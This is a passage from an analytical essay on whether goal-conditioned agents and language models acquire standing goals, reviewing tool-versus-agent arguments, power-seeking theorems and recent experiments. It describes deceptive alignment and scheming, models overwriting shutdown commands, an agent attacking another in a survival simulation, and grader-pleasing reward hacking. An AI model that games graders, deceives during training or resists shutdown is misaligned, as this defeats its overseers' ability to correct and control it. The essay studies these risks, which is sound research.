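Most of these models therefore chose goals much as a policy that maximized only success would. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a language model can practice widely without an outside rule. But it had to choose a goal in every round of the game, and exploring didn't require it to give up a goal it had been given, so its behavior isn't evidence that it has a standing goal of becoming competent. None of the models had been trained as autotelic agents, and newer models may choose differently.

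### Whether self-generated goals are the agent's own

Developmental robotics, which models how children learn, has a different view of what makes a goal an agent's own. Colas and colleagues use children as their example because they invent problems and judge for themselves whether they have solved them. Colas and colleagues also borrow the psychologists Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding.

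This definition doesn't require a goal to last. If a child spends an afternoon building a tower of blocks and never builds another, the tower was still her own goal. Likewise, growing a plant is an autotelic agent's own goal if the agent came up with it, acts on it and judges the result. Requiring a machine's goals to persist would set a standard that many human goals don't meet.

This is a reasonable use of the word "own", but it depends on what we count as part of the agent. For example, at the start of each episode, DeepMind's game-playing program Agent57 picks how to weigh the game's reward against a bonus for exploring. Its developers treated the mechanism that makes this choice as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we include it, Agent57 becomes autotelic.

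Agent57's code and behavior are the same under both descriptions. XLand players would also count as autotelic if we treated the task filter as part of the player. So knowing that a goal is the agent's own in this sense doesn't let us predict what the policy would do if somebody disconnected the generator.

A defender of the developmental view could reply that people will run the whole system, including the generator. A household robot with a working generator would keep looking for new skills whether the rule was in its code or in its policy. This is a good reason to test the whole system as well as the policy, by giving the robot an instruction while the generator is running and seeing whether it leaves the job unfinished to practice something new. When the SIMA Team tested SIMA 2's progress in ASKA, their instructions replaced the task setter's, so this conflict didn't arise.

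If a robot did abandon its work to practice because of a rule in the generator's code, engineers could delete the rule. If the cause were a preference in the policy's weights, they would have to find it and train it away.

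## The argument that generalist training yields tools without goals

Training on many goals might leave a policy with no such preference to find. Stated as strongly as possible, the argument for this has four steps:

1. Training varies the goal widely, and independently of everything else in the scene.
2. An agent that prefers one fixed outcome under every goal loses reward under the goals that conflict with it.
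3. Training reduces whatever loses reward, so it removes the preference.
4. What remains is a competence with no aim until a user supplies one.

An XLand player that likes being near yellow spheres would do worse than one that doesn't whenever the goal is to avoid them or to get somewhere else quickly. It would often meet such conflicts across 3.4 million training tasks, while an agent trained only to fetch yellow spheres would never meet one. If the argument is right, a generalist is less likely than a specialist to have a goal of its own.

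### Where the argument comes from

The argument draws on several authors, most of whom were writing about other subjects. Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter and reports it to the user, while an agent calculates the action and carries it out. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. He says a generally intelligent tool would likewise have "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind".

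An XLand player is an agent by this definition because it carries out its own actions. Karnofsky's claim also depends on whether programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, and a network that turns camera images directly into movements has no obvious place to separate them. He made no claim about how training on many goals affects a network.

In Holden Karnofsky's tool AI, as in a goal-conditioned policy, the user supplies the thing to maximize. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reproduces Karnofsky's outline, in which the program builds a utility function from the user's input, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest utility. Yudkowsky objects that no real planner can check every action. Its answer therefore depends on which plans its search finds easily as well as on the utility function. Such a planner could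 favor the same kind of plan under many goals without having a standing goal.

A forum comment, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, defines a tool as something whose goal comes from someone else. This raises the question of how a machine ordered to reach a goal differs from one programmed with the same goal. There may be no difference until the user gives a new order. The tool then switches to the new goal, while the agent continues to pursue the old one at least in part.

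The engineer K. Eric Drexler comes closer to the full argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he proposes that we think of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. He holds that open-ended learning driven by curiosity doesn't imply problematic goals. He also describes how optimization could remove unwanted behavior. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because the ability would slow it down, an efficient translation system won't plan routes. A trained service might still perform tasks its developers don't know about, he writes, but these won't be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives".

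Drexler expects this to reduce risk when tasks are limited in time and scope and the system is penalized for using resources and causing side effects. XLand penalizes its players only for taking time. A player that knocks over every object on its way loses no reward unless doing so delays or undoes its goal.

In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) says that AI systems by default show "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task. He argues that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play it. This fits XLand, where the next episode starts whatever the player does, so training never rewards a player for causing it to start. But for the same reason, training would never penalize a wish to keep playing. Drexler grants that reinforcement learning, imitation of people and commercial pressure can all produce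 self-preserving or goal-directed behavior in particular systems, but he claims that such behavior depends on design choices, so developers can address it.

Two other works often come up on this side of the debate. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah, who later led the study with the misleading partner and the shields, argued that no theorem about rational choice implies that an advanced AI must pursue goals. He allowed that goal-directed systems might arise for other reasons, such as people wanting to build them. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize an argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers. They also doubt that trained networks contain a separate slot that holds a goal. A goal-conditioned agent has such a slot at its input, so their doubt applies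 only to whether it has a second one inside.

None of these authors shows that varying the goal removes fixed preferences. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a broader claim. He contrasts the "context-invariant drives" of evolved creatures with the context-dependent targets of AI systems, and says that a system will just sit there if nobody is asking it anything. Whether a system sits still depends partly on the software around the network. A chatbot does, because its program runs only when someone sends a message, but the version of SIMA 1 without language kept acting because its program requested an action at every step.

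### How strongly training removes a preference

Suppose an agent earns 500 rewarded steps per task on average, and a taste for yellow spheres costs it 5 steps on 1% of tasks. The taste lowers its average return by 0.05 steps, or 0.01%. Other preferences have very different effects:

| Preference | Change in average return |
|---|---|
| A 5-step detour on 1% of tasks | −0.05 (0.01%) |
| A 5-step detour on every task | −5 (1%) |
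| A 100-step delay on half of tasks | −50 (10%) |
| Standing on the left once the goal is met | 0 |
| A habit that saves 2 steps on 90% of tasks and costs 10 on the rest | +0.8 (0.16%) |

The argument works well for the larger losses. A player that arrived 100 steps late on half its tasks would do clearly worse than its rivals, and training would have many chances to correct the delay.

For the smallest loss, the outcome depends on how training compares policies. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 200, detecting a difference of 0.05 in average return at twice the standard error would take about 128 million episodes with the taste and as many without it. An XLand agent trained for only about 222 million episodes (200 billion steps, at 900 per episode). The part of XLand training that compared whole agents and copied the stronger ones would therefore almost never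 detect this taste.

Reinforcement learning can do better because it adjusts particular actions in particular situations. On tasks where the detour comes up, taking it makes a difference of 5 steps, and about 12,800 episodes with the detour and 12,800 without it are enough to detect that difference. The agent would meet more than 2 million such tasks, so training has enough evidence to remove even this taste, provided the network can learn to act differently in those situations and the agent sometimes skips the detour.

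The last condition matters, because an entrenched taste gets less correction. If the agent makes the detour with probability p, and θ is the log-odds of making it, then the expected return on these tasks changes with θ at the rate

−5p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is −1.25, but at p = 0.99 it is about −0.05, which is 25 times weaker. An agent that almost always makes the detour rarely finds out what would have happened without it.

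Training does not select against a preference that doesn't lower reward on the training tasks. The preference may be harmless, like standing on the left after success, or it may do harm only in situations that never came up in training. For example, the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had trained on episodes too short to include that situation.

A habit that helps on average is even harder to remove. The last habit in the table raises the average return, so training should reinforce it at first. The best policy would use the habit only where it helps, gaining 1.8 steps per task instead of 0.8. But the network has to learn separately when not to use it, and learning this adds only 0.2% to its return.

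The o3 checkpoints' growing preference for what they believed the grader wanted may be a real case of generalist training producing a goal. Their training covered many tasks, but pleasing the grader earned reward on all of them, so varying the tasks did not discourage it.

A preference that barely slows an agent in training can also slow it much more later. If an agent will take 5 extra steps to touch a yellow sphere, and each training room has at most one sphere, the preference adds at most 5 steps per task. In a warehouse with 10,000 spheres, it could add 50,000 steps. The average return in training does not measure this potential delay.

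### Objectives that differ from the training objective

Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well on the training objective, and the network it finds may itself search for plans that score well by some internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard a mesa-objective. Training checks only how the network behaves, so the mesa-objective can differ from the training objective if both lead to the same behavior on the training tasks.

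"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that varied tasks will favor learned search, since a network can't store a separate response to every situation. Training on varied tasks, which is supposed to remove goals, might therefore produce networks that plan toward objectives.

A defender of the tool argument can reply that the learned search could take its objective from the goal input every time, since an agent that always planned toward yellow spheres would fail under thousands of goals. This is a good reply as long as the agent pursues its objective openly. But Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that understands that training will change its objective if it performs badly. To keep that objective, it pursues the goals it is given until training ends. The hidden objective would barely reduce its performance under any training goal, so adding more goals would not remove it.

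Such an agent would have to know that it is in training and care about what happens after the episode ends. XLand players had no text to learn this from, and by one outside estimate their network has only about 3.5 million parameters, fewer than the number of synapses in a fruit fly. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about AI training, so the objection applies much more to SIMA 2, which is built on a language model, than to XLand players.

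In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines which goals training would select. A model that scores well might pursue the goal its designers specified, some other goal that leads to the same behavior, or reward within the episode. It might also be a schemer, which performs well to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of a schemer at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme, partly because a great many goals would motivate scheming.

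Belrose and Pope reject this counting argument. They reply that similar counting would predict that neural networks always memorize their training data and fail on anything new, since far more networks do that than generalize. Their reply shows that counting possible goals can't tell us which ones training produces, but not that training produces none. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't address whether training produces goals either, because it assumes a goal-directed model from the start.

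Drexler's point about computation doesn't rule out hidden objectives, even though an agent needs computation to pursue them. A network of fixed size uses about the same amount of computation at every step, whatever it is working out, and XLand's reward doesn't penalize computation. Training would push against a hidden objective only if it took up enough of the network to make the agent worse at its tasks.

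### Why people turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that even if advice-only systems are safe, people won't keep using them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that human approval becomes the bottleneck. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, then making the algorithm infinitely fast only doubles the system's speed:

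1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

A competitor whose system acts without a person can move much faster. A system also learns better if it can choose what to look at, which data to learn from and how long to think. An agent can imitate a tool by only communicating, so with enough data it should never do worse than one.

Yudkowsky's reply adds that much software, such as the controls that adjust a car's fuel mix, already acts without human approval. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default, and the forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asks how well that expectation has held up. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft wrote and ran thousands of programs without anyone approving each one, as we would expect from Gwern's argument.

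Gwern's objection concerns tools in Karnofsky's sense, which advise instead of acting, but goal-conditioned agents already act. Someone who buys a household robot wants it to do the dishes instead of explaining how, and to stop and answer the door when told to. A standing goal would make the robot a worse product. Commercial pressure therefore favors systems that act, but not systems with goals of their own.

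Malice or carelessness could still produce misaligned agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that anyone who can build well-behaved systems can probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. It also quotes Drexler's disclaimer that he doesn't mean "to disregard agent-focused concerns".

Long tasks create a different problem. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the link in the title "almost tautological". He uses "wanting" in a behaviorist sense, judged only by what a system does. A system that works toward an outcome for months and finds a way around each obstacle behaves as though it wants that outcome. But it could behave this way with a supplied goal that it drops as soon as the assignment ends, so the behavior doesn't imply a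 standing goal.

The longer the tasks, the fewer goals an agent can be trained on in the same number of steps. At XLand's speed of 900 steps in two minutes, a month-long task would take about 19 million steps. The 200 billion steps that gave each agent 222 million episodes would cover only about 10,000 such tasks. Training would have far fewer chances to expose a preference that conflicts with only a few goals.

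Soares and Yudkowsky restarted the public argument in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Clearer Thinking's interview with Soares, covers "alien drives" that emerge when developers grow a system instead of crafting it. The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a hostile AI could destroy humanity, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The post reads the book as claiming only that we can treat AI as if it had desires, so the two sides are closer than the post's title suggests. They differ over whether treating AI this way predicts what it will do.

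In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compares people to a child who fears shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds "true creatures" instead of a pile of clothes. He describes current systems as powerful and somewhat unpredictable, but a system can be unpredictable without having a lasting goal.

### What readers made of XLand

When DeepMind published the XLand results in 2021, readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk, disagreed about what the agents represented. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, called the work a proof of concept for general, goal-directed AI. He compared the agents to GPT-1, OpenAI's small first GPT model, and expected that two more papers and much more computing power would produce the equivalent of GPT-3.

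Other readers thought this went too far. The simulated physics never changed, the goals were limited to simple combinations of facts, and on some tasks the players seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until something worked. One critic noted that recognizing success is much easier than planning for it. Kokotajlo agreed that the players didn't seem smart, but thought their simple strategies would improve smoothly with scale.

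The dispute was mostly about competence. Kokotajlo counted any system that behaves in a goal-directed way as an agent, including AlphaGo. A player that pursues each goal it is given well but has no standing goal would meet this definition, so his reading is compatible with the tool argument.

Another reader asked what the players were pursuing, and suggested that they used the goal input only as information about how to get reward. This is a reasonable description of training, but it has little support as a claim about what the trained players pursue, because they never observe their reward. The same reader proposed adding assistants that would have to infer another agent's goal from its behavior. Such an assistant would always have the same task, helping its partner, whatever goal the partner received.

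An analysis on LessWrong criticized DeepMind for relying on its task filter, which kept tasks at a useful difficulty, and predicted that more intelligent agents would need something like curiosity. If developers acted on this prediction by rewarding an agent for novelty under every goal, the second step of the tool argument would fail, because a preference for novelty would earn reward on every task and training on varied goals would reinforce it.

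### Redirecting a trained search

The researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2022 that developers could align an advanced AI by retargeting its search. He assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside the network, that this process represents its target separately, and that researchers will learn to read the network's concepts. They could then find the target and replace it with the concept they want, such as the user's intent, and the network would keep its competence.

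Such a system could have a goal of its own even if it were easy to redirect. In his proposal, Wentworth assumes that the search already has a target before anyone edits it. A successful edit would show that the target was separable from the competence, but the old target could have been a standing goal until then. The maze network is a small example. It already tended to go to the cheese and the corner, and Mini and colleagues could redirect it by changing one number.

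Redirecting an agent through its goal input is a different test, and it gives some evidence against a strong standing goal. Suppose we think it equally likely that an agent has no standing goal, a weak one or a strong one. It passes a redirection test if it achieves almost every new goal we give it. Say that an agent with no standing goal passes 95% of the time, one with a weak standing goal 90%, and one with a strong standing goal 20%. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

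- no standing goal: 0.95 / 2.05, or 46%
- a weak standing goal: 0.90 / 2.05, or 44%
- a strong standing goal: 0.20 / 2.05, or 10%.

The numbers are invented, but any similar ones give the same result. The test nearly rules out a strong standing goal but hardly distinguishes a weak one from none. Each additional goal of the same kind would add little evidence, because an agent that gives up a few steps for a yellow sphere still achieves nearly everything it is told to do. A more informative test would use goals the agent would probably fail if it acted on the suspected preference, such as winning a race with a yellow sphere just off the track.

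## Instrumental subgoals under supplied goals

An agent could pass every such test and still seek power, because a supplied goal can make power useful. Suppose someone tells a household robot with no standing goal to clean the kitchen by six o'clock. If its battery is low, it has a reason to charge first. If a child is about to switch it off, it has a reason to move out of reach, because it can't clean while switched off. Neither reason requires the robot to care about electricity or survival, and both disappear once the kitchen is clean.

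### Why many goals recommend the same means

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves and acquire resources. He calls these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that only wants to play chess. It resists being turned off because it could play no more games once off. It also breaks into other machines to copy itself and steals resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

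In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, whatever their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. Bostrom also restricts the argument for self-preservation to goals that extend some way into the future, so an agent whose assignment ends at six has no such reason to protect itself at seven.

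### Counting rankings

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), published in its final form in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this argument into mathematics. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him (outcome A). If he goes right, he can reach either an apple (B) or a cherry (C). There are six ways to rank the three outcomes:

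| Best | Middle | Worst | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | Left |
| A | C | B | Left |
| B | A | C | Right |
| B | C | A | Right |
| C | A | B | Right |
| C | B | A | Right |

Going right is the better choice under four of the six rankings because it leaves two outcomes to choose from. This is true even though staying alive has no value for its own sake in any of the rankings.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best return available from it, averaged over many reward functions. If the value of each final outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2. A choice of two raises this to 2/3, and a choice of three to 3/4. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. But an action that leads to a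 state with more power isn't always optimal more often. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3.

### What "retargetable" and "most" mean

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Let θ be a parameter that affects a decision, such as the list of values for A, B and C, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X. The orbit of θ contains every version of θ we can make by shuffling the values among the outcomes. The table above shows one orbit.

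Let L be the set {A} and R the set {B, C}. A decision procedure is retargetable from L to R if some fixed shuffle turns every θ that favors L into one that favors R. It is n-fold retargetable if n different shuffles do this and never produce the same result twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit of an n-fold retargetable procedure,

(number of θ with p(R | θ) > p(L | θ)) ≥ n × (number of θ with p(L | θ) > p(R | θ)).

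In the theorem, "most" means only that this inequality holds. In the Pac-Man case, n is 2 because swapping A's value with either B's or C's works.

The condition is easier to meet than the word "retargetable" suggests. A procedure that always goes left fails it, but one that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets it, even though changing θ has no effect on what that procedure does.

In the paper, θ is usually the reward function used in training, so retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policies it produces. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about collecting treasure in a temple. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so rewarding items elsewhere can't retarget it. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, including one with a sword.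 If the reward is higher for a key in the first room than for the sword, the agent can stay there, but if we swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power.

We can apply the same theorem to a single goal-conditioned network by using its goal input g as θ. If the network can follow "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C", it goes right for two of the three goals. The theorem requires the agent to be easy to redirect, which is also the property that makes it look like a safe tool.

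### From the count to a real agent

The theorem counts goals without weighting them by how often people choose them. If 80% of instructions are to reach A, an obedient agent goes left 80% of the time. Real instructions could make power-seeking either less or more common than it would be if every goal were equally likely. Fetching a glass of water requires almost no resources, while extra resources help at every step of making a company as profitable as possible.

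The result also depends on what the goals are about. Suppose that only one of the five possible first actions in Montezuma's Revenge avoids death. If goals rank the situations the player can end up in, most goals favor the safe action. If goals rank the first actions themselves, four times as many favor a fatal action as favor the safe one. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second kind of retargeting less worrying but also less useful. XLand goals are mostly about the positions of objects and players, so they are closer to goals that rank situations.

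Short episodes give an agent little time to benefit from power. Suppose an XLand player takes 100 steps to fetch a ramp, which then saves it 30 steps on each object it has to reach. Fetching the ramp saves time overall only if there are at least four objects, and the player loses the ramp when the episode ends. An agent with a month-long assignment would have far more reason to gather tools first.

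The theorem describes a tendency across goals, which need not correspond to anything inside the agent. An agent told to reach A walks into the ghost, but the same agent given thousands of varied instructions would avoid the ghost most of the time.

### Philosophical objections

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the convergence thesis on a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. He proves that for any two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The Pac-Man result differs because the agent there gets to choose later, and extra outcomes create a bias only if the agent can choose among them. Suppose going right led instead to a coin toss between the apple and the cherry, and the three outcomes were worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six rankings would then favor left, two would favor right, and two would be ties.

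Gallow finds a bias toward having more choices. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent usually waits. But the option with more choices isn't always the safer one. In another example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random, it will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

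He also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. And for some goals, seeking power gets in the way. An agent that has to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to gather resources.

The milk example is more relevant to supplied goals than the results about random desires are, because when a person has chosen the goal, we can ask directly whether power would help achieve it.

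Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues power might not pursue much of it. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and a robot that charges its battery before cleaning seeks far less than that. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes a more basic objection: the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

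Tarsney defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He concedes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, if one road leads to ten northern towns and another to ten southern ones, neither gives more power in general. But he argues that the thesis predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well under almost any goal. No XLand player has such an option, but a much more capable agent might, even if its goal came from a user.

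Critics also disagree about whether agents will protect their goals. Gallow finds a bias toward doing so. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change its desires and be certain to get the first prize. If the three possible results have independent random values, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reply that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because once the agent abandons a goal, not pursuing it is no longer a failure to pursue a goal it has. Their claim is about what rationality requires, so a trained agent could still learn to block new instructions if blocking them had earned reward.

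### Telling a standing goal from repeated planning

Suppose an agent picks up the key to a storeroom under each of the twenty goals it receives. It might have a standing goal of keeping the storeroom accessible, or it might work out each time that the object it needs could be inside. Testing it on twenty more goals wouldn't help much in deciding between these explanations, because both predict the same behavior.

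As with the yellow sphere, the experimenter should instead make the key useless for the current goal and see whether the agent still takes a detour to get it. For example, the goal object could be in plain view outside the storeroom, with the key eight steps out of the way.

The key has to be completely useless, however. Suppose there were a 5% chance that the object would roll into the storeroom and the door would lock, and that not having the key would then add 200 steps. Having the key would save an average of 0.05 × 200 = 10 steps, so a sensible planner would fetch it. The experimenter therefore has to rule out such accidents and let the agent learn that they can't happen.

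If an agent still fetches a key after it has become useless, training may have turned a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment on Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent trained on a learned reward function. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned function rewarded reaching the top rung because the real reward usually followed, and the agent stayed on that rung indefinitely.

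### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) rewards agents for empowerment, roughly how much control their actions give them over the future. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents learned to gather wood and saplings and to kill or dodge enemies, and in a larger version they built a house for defense. In a soccer task, an agent moved close to the ball, then switched to a different mode of behavior to kick it. Because the training rewarded this control directly, the gathering isn't evidence that ordinary goals lead to it. But an observer who saw only the gathering couldn't tell these agents from ones that needed the wood for a supplied goal.

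Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested a language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as math and coding. At each point, the researchers gave it the same 76 scenarios about behavior such as deception, evading shutdown and copying itself. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed this kind of instrumental behavior.

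| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behavior |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| After preferences | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 (22.4%) |
| Final model | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the example answers to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources or deceiving anyone does little to help a model get a math or coding problem right. This fits the view that it matters whether power helps with the particular goals used in training.

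The decline is more reliable than the exact rates. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which could have hidden some behavior if later versions of the model reasoned longer. The model only wrote about what it would do. In one scenario, the researchers asked the model how it would handle climate skeptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not notice, so the prompt supplied the goal and invited deception.

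Other experiments let language models act. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the game description, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, and all four models are now old. GPT-4o's sensitivity to the wording is evidence against a fixed survival drive, though it may have treated death in a game as unimportant.

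*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models had to solve a series of math problems and were told partway through to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when instructed not to. The supplied goal may be enough to explain this without a drive for self-preservation, since a model that shuts down can't finish the problems. An experimenter could test this explanation by sending the shutdown command after the last problem. If the model still overwrote it, finishing the problems couldn't be the reason. Likewise, METR attributes the attack on Hugging Face largely to the agents' interest in a test's scorer, which doesn't require a standing goal of gaining power.
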